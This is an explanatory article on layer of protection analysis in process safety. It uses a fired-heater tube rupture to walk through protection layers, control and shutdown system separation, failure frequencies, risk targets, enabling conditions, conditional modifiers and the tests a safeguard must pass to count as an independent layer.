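# Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) and how it counts automated and AI-driven control

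## What LOPA is and which plant systems it counts

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified risk assessment method for refineries, chemical plants and other sites where a process can catch fire, explode or release something toxic. Engineers use it to judge whether a process has enough safeguards. An analyst takes one way an accident could happen, estimates how often its cause occurs, multiplies that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails, and compares the result with a frequency the company has decided to tolerate. The figures are usually accurate only to within about a factor of ten. Chemical companies developed the method in the 1990s. In *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) say engineers have probably carried out several million such analyses since then.

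Much of what an analyst counts is automated equipment. Analysts must include an AI system in the same calculation if it runs a process or is proposed as a safeguard, and how they count it depends on distinctions that engineers drew for ordinary control equipment.

### A heater that loses its flow

A fired heater is a large industrial furnace that burns fuel gas to heat a liquid flowing through metal tubes. The flowing liquid also cools the tube walls. If the flow stops, the tubes get hotter, weaken and finally burst, and the liquid pours into the firebox.

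How bad that is depends on the liquid. Ed Marszal is president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and has sat since 1994 on the American committee for shutdown-system standards. In a podcast from Kenexis he points out that a burst water tube means a little equipment damage, while some refinery heaters hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and hydrogen sulfide at more than 1,000 pounds per square inch. Suppose that the liquid is flammable and that a burst tube may kill a worker standing nearby. Four systems bear on that accident:

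| System | What it does | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flow control loop | Measures the flow of liquid and adjusts it to the intended rate | Ordinary control system |
| Tube-temperature alarm | Warns the operator that the tube metal is too hot, so that the operator can cut the firing | Ordinary control system, plus a person |
| Minimum-fire action | On low flow, turns the fuel valve down to a small flame | Ordinary control system |
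| Fuel shutdown | On low flow, shuts off the fuel gas and puts the burners out | Separate shutdown system |

Plants have the minimum-fire action as well as the fuel shutdown because a full shutdown is expensive. Operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burners in sequence, and they may also have to restart a reactor or distillation column downstream. According to Marszal, tubes generally last many minutes after a complete loss of flow, and sometimes hours or days. Some companies therefore delay the shutdown and let the control system turn the flame down first. If a pump has failed and the spare starts in time, the burners stay lit.

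The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) received reports of at least eight tube ruptures between 2020 and 2024. It investigated one from November 2023 at a renewable-diesel plant in California. According to CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025), an open valve that should have been closed sent much of the liquid around the heater instead of through it. Cover plates on the air inlets of two burners worsened the overheating, since unburnt fuel probably rose and ignited higher up. Tube metal with a design temperature of 1,120 °F reached 1,710 °F.

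That heater had an automatic fuel shutdown for low flow. But the liquid left its intended path downstream of the shutdown's flow meter, so the meter kept registering adequate flow and the shutdown never triggered. Staff had sent a worker to turn off burners by hand, and he was standing beside the heater when the tube burst. He survived, with third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of his body.

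### The layers around a process

The main standard for shutdown systems in the process industries is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The introduction to its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), puts inherently safe design ahead of protective equipment in most situations. For example, a heater full of water needs much less protection than one full of hydrogen and oil. Where design cannot remove the hazard, engineers add protective systems, and IEC 61511 includes a diagram of how these surround the process. People in the industry call the diagram the onion, and Marszal remembers it from books of around 1992, well before the standard.

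The process is in the middle. The first layer around it is control and monitoring, where the ordinary control system and the operators who supervise it keep flows and temperatures where they should be. The heater's flow control loop is part of this layer.

The second layer, prevention, acts after control has failed but before anything has escaped. It includes relief valves, the automatic shutdown system, and alarms that prompt an operator to bring the process back to a safe state. The third layer, mitigation, reduces the harm once there has been a release. For example, a fire detector that turns on water sprays keeps a fire smaller, and a scrubber washes toxic vapor out of escaping gas. The outermost layers are the plant's own emergency response, such as its fire brigade, and then the surrounding community's response, including municipal firefighters.

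The diagram groups safeguards by function, so safeguards shown separately may share equipment. The tube-temperature alarm is preventive, but in Marszal's account of the heater it may reach the operator through the same control system that forms the innermost layer. The minimum-fire action is also preventive and runs on the control system. A single computer fault can therefore disable two safeguards in different layers.

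### Why control and shutdown are separate systems

Engineers call the ordinary control system the basic process control system, or BPCS. *Basic Process Control System*, from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines a BPCS as a system that takes in signals from the process, its equipment, other systems or an operator, and produces outputs that make the process run in the desired manner. The definition also excludes any system that performs a safety function for which someone claims a formal grade of reliability. A BPCS may still do a great deal for safety, as the minimum-fire action does, without having gone through the design and checking that such a grade requires.

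The safety instrumented system, or SIS, does go through it. An SIS includes the sensors, the logic that reads them, and the valves or switches that act on the process. For the heater, these are a flow meter, a logic unit and a valve in the fuel line. One SIS usually carries out many safety instrumented functions, or SIFs. In another Kenexis episode, Marszal explains the official definition of a SIF as a safety function that an SIS implements. Closing the fuel valve on low flow is one SIF. Each SIF has a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and each step up means about ten times more risk reduction.

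A flow control loop works continuously, while the fuel shutdown may sit idle for a year or more and then have to work at once. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes a protective system as low-demand if it has to act no more than about once a year. HSE's *Control systems* uses the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not work when needed, as the measure of reliability for such a system. Testing is important because a dangerous fault in an idle system can stay hidden until somebody looks for it.

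The main argument for separating the control system from the SIS is that the control system is often the source of the problem. If a faulty flow transmitter has caused the low flow, a shutdown that uses the same transmitter cannot be relied on to detect it. *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), a guide from an industry group called the 61508 Association, lists this kind of shared failure first among five reasons for separation. Its other reasons are that separation leaves engineers free to change the control system, which they do far more often than they change the shutdown system, and gives assessors a smaller system to validate. Separation also improves security, because changes to control functions or data then don't affect the SIS, and reduces the analysis needed to show that both systems are sound.

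The degree of separation between control and safety systems varies, though. In the oldest arrangement, the two systems have separate hardware, networks and engineering workstations, often from different suppliers. The next arrangement adds a simple data link between them. In what the 61508 Association calls an integrated system, the logic units are still separate but share a network and perhaps a workstation. In a common system, control and safety functions run in the same logic unit. The association reported in 2017 that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent and common ones still few, and it warned that cyber risk rises with integration. A box marked "SIS" on a diagram therefore doesn't show how separate the safety system is from the control system.

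### Where the method came from

Before LOPA, the number of safeguards on a process could be decided by emotional appeals and "occasionally simply by the loudness or persistence of an individual". Dowell, Bridges and their co-authors recalled this in *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the method's first textbook, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE).

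In the late 1980s the American chemical industry's trade association put "sufficient layers of protection" into its code of practice, and in 1993 CCPS published a guide to plant automation that included an early version of LOPA. Several companies then developed the method independently. Dowell and Bridges (2018), in *LOPA*, date their own work to the mid-1990s, Dowell's at Rohm and Haas and Bridges's at ARCO Chemical and the consultancy JBF Associates. In October 1997 a number of companies presented their versions at a CCPS conference in Atlanta, where attendees agreed that someone should write a book on the method. A CCPS committee wrote it, and it was published in 2001.

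Two companion volumes followed. AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013, though engineers often cite it as 2014) covers extra probabilities that an analyst may enter, such as the chance that a release ignites. The second, from 2015, has more examples of causes and safeguards and, according to AIChE, more guidance on what numbers to give them. Bridges contributed to both and was the main author of the second until 2012. He and his co-authors now see "dangerous precedents" in both books.

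In the mid-1990s, chemical companies and the American instrument society ISA were drafting the first standards for shutdown systems. Some drafts would have set a minimum SIL for any accident of a given severity, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. Under such a rule, the heater would need the same grade of fuel shutdown with or without the alarm and the minimum-fire action. Bridges and colleagues write that some of the originators needed LOPA as a defense against this approach.

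The 2001 textbook makes the milder claim that some companies started with grading SIFs, and it lists other aims such as screening scenarios for fuller study and identifying which equipment is truly critical. The two accounts are fairly consistent, but largely the same people wrote both, so neither is much of a check on the other.

The complaint was reasonable, but it also left companies using LOPA with an incentive to count as many of their existing safeguards as they can, to avoid buying another shutdown function. That is probably one reason the method has such strict rules about what counts.

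### Between the HAZOP and the fault tree

Dowell subtitled his 1997 conference paper "A New PHA Tool, After HAZOP, Before Fault Tree", and that is still the quickest way to place the method. (PHA is process hazard analysis, the general name for studies of this kind.)

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured discussion in which a team goes through the plant section by section and asks how it could deviate from the design, for example through no flow or high pressure. For each deviation, the team records causes, consequences and existing safeguards. LOPA uses these entries as its input. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511 that matches HAZOP entries to LOPA entries almost column for column. The HAZOP's cause becomes LOPA's initiating cause, and its existing safeguards become the candidate protection layers.

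LOPA has no step for finding accidents that the HAZOP missed, a limit that ISA also notes. In the case of the California heater, the company's hazard analyses missed the possible diversion of flow, as did its search for such diversions after a similar accident at another of its refineries in 2018. A LOPA built on those studies would have left that scenario out.

Engineers disagree about how much LOPA to do and who should do it. The draft annex calls for a team that includes an operator, a process engineer, a control engineer and a risk specialist. Dowell and Bridges say LOPA was originally meant for a single analyst, who would work after the HAZOP, consult others as needed, and analyze perhaps one to ten scenarios for every hundred plant sections studied. They argue that brainstorming and calculating call for different frames of mind, and that a team that keeps switching between them may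 miss a hazard. In their experience, companies start by running LOPA on everything, then conclude that for about 95 percent of scenarios it may add too little to the HAZOP team's own judgment to be worth the effort. Both men work for a consultancy in this field, but they are recommending less use of a method they invented.

Full quantitative risk analysis is slower than LOPA and costs more. It relies on two kinds of diagram, fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from one unwanted event and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it, so it can represent a part that two safeguards share. AIChE's *Supporting LOPA with Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) recommends more advanced tools of this kind where LOPA's assumptions, including independence, do not fit the plant. An event tree starts from a cause and works forward, splitting at each safeguard into one branch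 for success and one for failure.

LOPA calculates the frequency of one path through an event tree, the one on which every protection layer fails. Suppose the heater's flow control loop fails. The first fork in the tree is whether the operator responds to the tube-temperature alarm in time. If not, the second is whether the minimum-fire action works, and if that fails too, the third is whether the fuel shutdown works. In Kenexis's training slides, *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, every success leads to "no event", and only the path on which everything fails leads to the accident.

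"No event" slightly overstates what a working safeguard achieves. The plant still has to restart after a successful fuel shutdown, and a water spray that works leaves a smaller fire. Anyone who needs to know about those outcomes has to draw the whole event tree.

Primatech notes that multiplying along the path is also valid only if all the events on it are independent. Their independence is already doubtful for the heater, because the alarm and the minimum-fire action run on the control system whose flow loop has just failed.

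## Setting up a scenario and calculating the protection still needed

A LOPA scenario is one cause paired with one consequence. For the heater, suppose the flow control loop fails and closes its valve, the tubes overheat, and one bursts and starts a fire that kills a worker. If the pump stops instead, the tubes overheat in the same way, but the analyst writes a second scenario because a safeguard that works against one cause may be useless against another. For example, an alarm that runs on the control system is less dependable when a failure of that system is the cause.

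The consequence has to be specific too. Vessels have to pass a water-pressure test at 130 or 150 percent of their relief valve's setting, depending on the design code, and Bridges and colleagues would not expect a catastrophic rupture below 300 or 400 percent of the maximum working pressure. Some companies therefore write two scenarios for rising pressure, one for a leak and one for a rupture. But Bridges and colleagues have also seen teams assume that a vessel breaks open as soon as its pressure passes the relief valve's setting.

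### Grading the severity

The analyst next grades the consequence on the company's severity scale. The training slides *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* use five grades, from first aid to multiple deaths, and put the heater fire in the fourth, a single death. The draft annex that Frederickson reproduces has three grades, and the middle one covers any serious injury as well as a death. A long hospital stay and a death therefore get the same target in the annex, while their targets in the slides differ by a factor of ten.

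A wrong severity grade can distort the result more than any later arithmetic error. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot in England, and the vapor exploded. The fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Nobody died, but the explosion happened early on a Sunday morning, and Bridges and colleagues think one during working hours could have killed a significant number of people. Before the accident, they write, most analysts would have expected the spilled petrol to burn as a pool inside the wall around the tank.

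Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group published guidance for such depots in 2009, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. According to the guidance, the earlier assumption was perhaps one death somewhere on the site, but operators should now assume an explosion that may damage occupied buildings. On the slides' scale, going from one death to several makes the target ten times stricter, so a tank that had enough protection on paper in 2004 could be short by a factor of ten with the same equipment.

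### How often the cause occurs

The initiating event is the failure or error that starts the scenario, and analysts state its frequency in events per year. They can estimate this from the plant's own history. In the draft annex's worked example, a reactor had lost its cooling water once in 15 years, and the team rounded this up to once in 10, or 0.1 a year. Where the plant has too little history, a team can use published failure rates for the equipment. Only failures that could start the scenario count, so if the scenario is loss of flow to a heater, the team excludes cases where the valve sticks fully open.

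*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calculates the frequency of a human error by multiplying the number of times a year somebody does the task by the probability of getting it wrong on one occasion. The draft annex gives 0.01 as a typical error probability for a trained person who is not under stress. A monthly task would then go wrong 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 times a year, close to the 0.1 that the training slides list. For a daily task, the slides list 1 error a year, which implies an error probability of about 1 in 365, much lower than the annex's 1 in 100.

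Most analysts take their numbers from a company table. The slides, for instance, list a failure rate of 0.1 a year for a control loop, a pump or a compressor. Plant staff often believe their own equipment fails less often. Bridges and colleagues are skeptical, because a site may have only 20 years of records, and its staff may not count failures they found and fixed before anything happened. Manufacturers' figures can be optimistic too, because they may come from idealized conditions.

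Teams also leave out causes. A review of tank-overflow LOPAs, prepared for HSE, found that the lists of initiating events were incomplete, so the analysts may have underestimated how often the safeguards would have to act.

### The floor for an ordinary control loop

When the cause is a failure of the ordinary control system (BPCS), clause 8.2.2 of IEC 61511 sets a minimum frequency that the analyst can assume. The assumed rate at which dangerous BPCS failures start accidents cannot be lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Marszal discusses this rule at length in a Kenexis podcast. A year has 8,760 hours, so the minimum is about 0.088 a year, or once in 11 years, and companies generally round it to 0.1 a year. The first edition of the standard, IEC (2003), has the same number and states that the rule applies to control systems that do not conform to the standard.

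The number matches the SIL scale. For functions that work continuously, the standard grades reliability by dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 covers rates from 10⁻⁶ up to 10⁻⁵. Anyone who assumes a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control loop is therefore claiming at least SIL 1 for it. Marszal thinks anyone who makes that claim must design, operate, maintain and test the loop as a safety-critical controller.

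He also thinks the floor is pessimistic. A very small plant might have 100 control loops. At 0.1 failures a year each, that would mean ten failures a year, almost one a month, and he doubts that real plants have anywhere near that many. He says the figure is more like a 90 or 99 percent confidence limit than a best estimate. He also says that somebody complains about it in every LOPA, and the rest of the team has to admit the complaint is right.

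His defense of the floor is mostly about people. An operator can switch a loop to manual control and leave it there, generally without a formal change procedure. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* argues similarly that small changes to control hardware and software may not get the scrutiny that a shutdown system gets. The British guidance applies the floor to the whole arrangement that keeps a tank at its normal level, including the operators, and a good operating record is not enough to go below it.

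A clean record is weak evidence that a loop fails less than once in ten years on average. A loop with that failure rate still has about a 22 percent chance of running for 15 years without a failure. Marszal would let a company argue for a better number through a more detailed analysis, but the company may end up having to design the loop to a SIL.

### How companies set the target

The target frequency is the highest yearly frequency that a company will tolerate for a consequence of a given severity. The United States has no official numerical limits, according to Marszal, so companies there use their own judgment. In Britain, HSE publishes criteria for whole sites, and companies can derive a target for one accident from those.

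*Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) describes how HSE's limits on fatal accidents can be calculated. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than once in 5,000 years, or 2×10⁻⁴ a year. To get limits for other death tolls, HSE keeps the number of deaths times the frequency constant. For 50 deaths at 2×10⁻⁴ a year, the product is 0.01, so the limit for a single death is 0.01 a year. HSE considers risks broadly acceptable below a second limit, which is 100 times lower, or 10⁻⁴ a year for a single death. Between the two limits, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

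The four consultants suggest that an existing site should aim for the middle of that range, 10⁻³ a year for one death, and a new site for the lower end, 10⁻⁴. They then divide these targets by ten, because a LOPA covers one accident and the site has others. This rule of thumb assumes about ten comparable accidents per site, which they concede will often be wrong.

| Severity | *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* | Stanley and colleagues, existing site | Stanley and colleagues, new site |
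| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe injury | 10⁻⁴ a year | 10⁻³ a year | 10⁻⁴ a year |
| One death | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁴ a year | 10⁻⁵ a year |
| Ten deaths | 10⁻⁶ a year | 10⁻⁵ a year | 10⁻⁶ a year |

The slides set the same target for any number of deaths above one, and the British proposal has a single grade for injuries, which it weights as a tenth of a death. The heater example uses a target frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years.

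All these targets are for an event that kills somebody, no matter who. Individual risk is the yearly chance that one particular person dies, from all the hazards that person faces. HSE treats an individual risk above 10⁻³ a year as intolerable for a worker and one below 10⁻⁶ as broadly acceptable. Stanley and colleagues often find companies mixing the two kinds of risk. Suppose the heater fire happens at 10⁻⁵ a year and kills one of six operators who share the shifts equally. Each operator's risk from the fire is then about 1.7×10⁻⁶ a year. Comparing the event's 10⁻⁵ with the limits for a person would overstate the fire's risk to any one operator and leave out the other hazards they face.

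Another mistake on the list is making the individual risk limit ten times stricter because ten people might die together. The risk to each person is the same however many others are at risk.

### Multiplying, and reading off the gap

With a cause, a frequency and a target, the analyst can do the calculation:

**Event frequency = initiating event frequency × enabling condition probabilities × PFDs of the protection layers × conditional modifier probabilities**

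PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. An enabling condition is a state that must hold for the initiating event to lead to the accident, such as freezing weather. A conditional modifier is a probability that applies after a release, such as the chance that someone is nearby. Many scenarios have neither, in which case both terms equal 1.

The initiating event must be a frequency, and all the other terms must be probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and have no unit. Suppose the heater's main pump fails 0.1 times a year, and a spare takes over unless it is out for repair, which happens twice a year for a week each time. An analyst who enters "2 a year" for the spare gets 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is wrong because it makes the loss of flow more frequent than the pump failure that causes it. The unit is also wrong, because multiplying two frequencies gives a number per year squared, which,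 as Bridges and colleagues remark, is the form of an acceleration. The right entry is the fraction of the year without a spare, 2 weeks in 52 or about 0.04, which gives a loss of flow about 0.004 times a year.

Here is the heater with illustrative figures:

| Step | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Flow control loop fails | 0.1 a year |
| Operator fails to respond to the tube-temperature alarm | 0.1 |
| Frequency of the fire without a fuel shutdown | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year |
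| Target frequency | 0.00001 a year |
| PFD that the fuel shutdown needs | 0.00001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.001 |

The slides and the draft annex list 0.1 as a typical PFD for an operator's response to an alarm. Using this value here assumes that the alarm still works after the flow loop has failed and leaves the operator enough time to act. The minimum-fire action gets no credit in this base case because it runs on the control system whose loop has failed.

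Without a shutdown function, the fire's frequency is 1,000 times the target, so the team has to reduce it. The draft annex has the team look for an inherently safer design first and turn to a SIF only if that fails. The SIF's required PFD is the target divided by the frequency without the SIF. Engineers also express this requirement as its reciprocal, a risk reduction factor of 1,000.

The SIL follows from a table in the standard. These are the ranges in the 2003 edition from IEC:

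| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, if the function works continuously |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

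A PFD of exactly 10⁻³ is the lowest that still counts as SIL 2. A fuel shutdown with a PFD of 5×10⁻³ is also SIL 2, but with it the fire would happen at 5×10⁻⁵ a year, five times the target. The specification therefore has to include the PFD or the risk reduction factor, not just the SIL.

Some companies avoid the problem by crediting each grade with only the weakest performance in its range. The slides' table of credits does this, giving a SIL 2 function a factor of 100 and a SIL 3 function a factor of 1,000. An analyst who used that table with the same cause, alarm and target would specify SIL 3 for the heater.

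The choice of target can matter just as much. At an existing British site with a target of 10⁻⁴ a year for one death, the shutdown needs a PFD of only 10⁻², the lowest PFD in the SIL 1 range.

### One cause at a time, or all together

The heater can also lose flow if its pump fails. Suppose this happens 0.1 times a year, there is no spare pump, and the alarm works equally well in that case. Each scenario on its own needs a shutdown with a PFD of 10⁻³. But the same shutdown has to handle both, and without it they would together cause 0.02 fires a year. To keep the total at 10⁻⁵ a year, the shutdown needs a PFD of 5×10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. A company therefore has to decide whether its target applies to each scenario or to all causes of the same accident combined.

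Under the formula in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, analysts calculate the frequency for each initiating event and add the results before comparing the total with the target. The annex from Frederickson also adds the frequencies. In its example, a column bursts and catches fire at 10⁻⁹ a year after a loss of cooling water and at 10⁻⁸ a year after a failure of the steam control loop, for a total of 1.1×10⁻⁸ a year. The second figure is ten times higher because the control loop, which cuts off the steam, is one of the safeguards against a loss of cooling water and is unavailable when its own failure is the cause.

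Not every company adds up the frequencies of a scenario's causes. According to *Risk Criteria Selection and the Impacts on the LOPA Process*, several prefer to, and adding helps make a safety function reliable enough for all the causes it faces but can have unintended effects on the rest of the safety work. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) warns that the total can become unrealistic when a complex scenario has many causes. The floor on control-loop failure rates probably helps inflate the total. Ten loops at 0.1 failures a year each add up to one failure a year, and if Marszal is right that 0.1 is too high for a typical loop, the total includes that excess ten times.

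Bridges and Dowell's consultancy, Process Improvement Institute, uses two criteria instead. In its *estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site*, the tolerable frequency is 10⁻³ a year for a scenario and 10⁻² a year for a site. By simple addition, a site with 1,000 scenarios at the limit should average one accident a year. In the firm's experience, the real rate for such a site is about one in 100 years. One of its explanations is that addition counts cases where several scenarios happen together more than once, which a fault tree would correct. If the scenarios are independent, that correction is small, and the chance of at least one accident in a year is still 63 percent. The firm also believes that its individual figures are conservative. This conservatism must account for most of the difference, along with the many scenarios that are presumably well below the limit.

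When a single shutdown has to handle every cause, adding the causes together seems right in principle, because the worker beside the heater is exposed to all of them. The company then has to use a target meant for the combined total. The tenfold allowance that Stanley and colleagues make is for other accidents on the site, so a company that also relies on it to cover extra causes of the same accident is using it twice.

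### Enabling conditions and a frozen pipe

AIChE defines an enabling condition as something that is neither a failure nor a protection layer but must be present for the scenario to proceed. Bridges and colleagues give the example of a water pipe in Houston with electric heating to keep it from freezing. The heating loses power once a year, but the pipe freezes only if the weather is cold enough at the time. They estimate that it is cold enough about one week in 52, a probability of 0.02. The pipe therefore freezes 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years.

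But freezing weather causes some power failures. The 0.02 is the chance that it is freezing at a random moment, whereas the formula requires the chance that it is freezing *when the power has failed*. Suppose that cold weather causes one in ten of the power failures. Those failures freeze the pipe 0.1 times a year, and the other nine-tenths add 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The total is about 0.12 a year, six times the first answer. If the cause and the condition are connected, the three engineers prefer to leave the condition out and use the full frequency of 1 a year. This overstates the risk unless nearly every power failure comes with a freeze, but it avoids having to estimate how many do.

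A condition can also change without anyone reopening the analysis. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a tank that can overflow only while it is filling. The number of fillings a year is a commercial matter, so an increase may never go through the site's procedures for managing technical changes.

### Time at risk

A common enabling condition is the time at risk, the fraction of the year during which an accident is possible. Bridges and colleagues call its misuse very dangerous and give the example of a batch reactor. Each batch takes eight hours, but a loss of cooling can make the reaction run away only during a critical two. The mistake is to multiply the number of batches a year by two hours and divide by the 8,760 hours in a year. With 500 batches, an illustrative number, this gives 0.11. If the cooling fails 0.1 times a year, the runaway frequency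 then appears to be 0.011 a year.

A pump can trip, a line can plug, or somebody can close a valve at any time, but the calculation counts only cooling failures that happen during the critical two hours. If an earlier failure goes unnoticed, the reactor enters the critical period with no cooling, and the operators may not discover the failure until the reaction runs away. If every failure stays hidden until then, the true frequency is the full 0.1 a year, nine times the calculated one.

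AIChE permits time at risk only for failures that are evident immediately or almost immediately, or where the plant can reliably find and correct hidden failures before the risky period begins. For the reactor, the plant could install alarms on the pressure and temperature of the cooling water and prohibit starting the critical phase while either alarm is active. Some plants first run a dummy batch to test the controls and utilities, and Bridges and his co-authors accept time at risk in that case.

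Even a correct time-at-risk fraction can hide a brief, severe danger. Suppose starting up the heater takes one day a year, and the risk of a death during startup is 10⁻³ per year. Averaged over the whole year, the risk is about 3×10⁻⁶, below the target of 10⁻⁵, but for that one day the worker faces 100 times the target rate. AIChE calls this peak risk, and its guidance explains why using time at risk may be inappropriate for rare, short operations with severe consequences.

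### Conditional modifiers

Enabling conditions apply before the release, and conditional modifiers generally apply after it. The usual modifiers are the probabilities that the release ignites, that somebody is present, and that the person dies.

Suppose somebody is near the heater half of the time, so the analyst enters a modifier of 0.5. The frequency of a death without the shutdown falls from 0.01 to 0.005 a year, and the shutdown's required PFD relaxes from 10⁻³, at the edge of SIL 2, to 2×10⁻³, well within it. A second modifier of 0.5, for the chance that the person does not escape, would relax the requirement to 4×10⁻³.

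The values that Bridges and colleagues recommend would not support the first of these. They recommend 0.5 for an area that workers occupy for less than eight hours a day, and 0.1 for a remote area where they spend less than an hour. But the value is 1 if people are present more than 0.3 of the time, if a human error started the scenario, or if the operator responds to an alarm by going to the area. The injured worker in California was beside the heater for a similar reason. So an analyst who takes credit for an alarm response that brings somebody to the heater cannot also take credit for nobody being there.

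In a separate table, Bridges and colleagues give an ignition probability of 1 where high temperature or pressure breaks the equipment. The probability can also be taken as 1 when a tube bursts inside a lit firebox, because a flame is already present.

Modifiers can also depend on each other. A large vapor cloud like the one at Buncefield probably needs calm, stable weather, which occurs mainly between 4 p.m. and 8 a.m. An analyst who enters a probability for such weather therefore has to combine it with the number of people on site at night. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* makes night-time occupancy the base case for this reason, with a separate check for calm weather during office hours. It also describes operators who used an ignition probability of 0.3 in their tank studies. That figure came from offshore blowouts and did not directly apply to an overflowing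 petrol tank, where the probability tends toward 1 as the release gets larger and longer.

A modifier also has to fit the company's severity scale. Some of LOPA's originators graded consequences by the size and condition of the release, and their targets already allowed for the chances of ignition, of someone being present, and of death. An analyst who adds a presence modifier to such a scale counts that chance twice. AIChE's rule is that conditional modifiers are appropriate only if the company's criteria are in terms of final harm, such as deaths, rather than the release itself.

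### Whether to use them at all

Bridges and colleagues prefer not to use enabling conditions or conditional modifiers. They say enabling conditions are "almost always used incorrectly", and that some analysts add extra probabilities only after a result comes out too high, to "cook" the numbers. They add that in actual catastrophes, estimates below 1 for the probability that people would be present have usually proved wrong. In at least one accident, operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from two shifts were there at shift change, troubleshooting the problem.

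AIChE permits enabling conditions and conditional modifiers if they serve the purpose of the analysis and match the company's risk criteria. The company should also have its own written rules, which may include default values and a cap on the total credit. According to AIChE's summary, most scenarios will not have an enabling condition. But AIChE also argues for using modifiers, because a company that always assumes ignition can significantly overstate some risks and loses the distinction between a release that will almost certainly ignite and one that probably won't.

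The two sides agree on most of the theory. Bridges and his co-authors accept that omitting a valid modifier overestimates the risk when severity is measured in deaths, and they publish values for companies that insist on using modifiers. They also complain that industry tends to overestimate risk and buys safety systems it does not need, though their own advice to leave modifiers out contributes to this. They object mainly to how analysts behave when a probability of 0.5 or 0.1 is available and a new shutdown function is expensive.

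That is a good reason to fix the permitted values before anyone has calculated a result, but a weaker reason to ban modifiers, since a company could check the evidence behind each one, as it has to do for each protection layer. For the heater, the stricter advice adds little burden. Without the presence modifier, the shutdown has to be twice as reliable, which is a small change in a calculation accurate to about a factor of ten. The company also does not have to prove that nobody will walk over to the burners when the alarm sounds.

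## Deciding whether a safeguard qualifies as an independent layer

In the heater calculation, the operator's response to the tube-temperature alarm has a PFD of 0.1, so it reduces the calculated fire frequency by a factor of ten. An analyst may take that credit only if the response is an independent protection layer (IPL), a safeguard that can stop the scenario by itself, regardless of what caused it or which other layers have failed.

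The published lists of tests for an IPL differ more in length than in content. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. The draft annex from Frederickson lists specificity, independence, dependability and auditability, and also requires the layer to reduce the risk at least tenfold. According to Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, CCPS has seven core attributes, including access security and management of change. CCPS splits effectiveness into functionality, integrity and reliability, and an auditor who asks how a layer's performance could degrade, as the British fuel storage guidance requires, should also notice tampering and unreviewed changes.

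### What each test rules out

A layer has to be specific to the scenario, meaning it can stop this particular accident. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, but an overheated tube can burst at normal pressure, so a relief valve gets no credit against the heater fire. The wall around a petrol tank holds spilled liquid but doesn't stop a cloud of vapor from exploding. *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)* also excludes training and preventive maintenance, which make failures less common but can't stop an accident that has already begun.

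Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, says a layer must "Detect, Decide, Deflect", unless it is passive, like a tank wall. In hazard studies, he often finds safeguards recorded only as an instrument's tag number, but an alarm on its own only detects. For a heater, the complete safeguard is "the operator cuts the fuel when the tube-temperature alarm sounds", and the temperature sensors have to be on tubes that would overheat.

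A safeguard is not independent if the cause of the scenario, or the failure of another layer, has already disabled it. If a power failure starts the scenario, an electric pump on the same supply does not count as a layer. If a tank overflows because its level gauge has stuck, an alarm driven by that gauge does not count either. Primatech suggests crediting only one of two dependent safeguards, either the one with the higher PFD or the one that has to act first.

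The heater's alarm and the failed loop use separate sensors, since the alarm measures tube temperature and the loop measures flow. Further rules determine whether they can share a control system. The operator and the shutdown system must also use different valves to cut the fuel if the analyst is to count both. If the operator's button closes the shutdown system's own valve and that valve sticks, neither can cut the fuel, so the analyst can count only one of them.

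Dependability means a PFD of 0.1 or lower. Gas detectors often have trouble meeting this threshold because they respond only to gas that reaches them. A detector that would miss one leak in five has a PFD of 0.2, so LOPA gives it no credit. An operator who would miss one alarm in five also gets no credit.

A layer is auditable only if the site can check it and keep records of it. A passer-by who notices a leak may well prevent an accident, but no one can test whether that will happen. The British guidance gives no credit for occasional checks, though it may allow some for regular rounds that a written procedure requires. For the heater, an auditor would expect calibration records for the temperature sensors and drill records for every operator.

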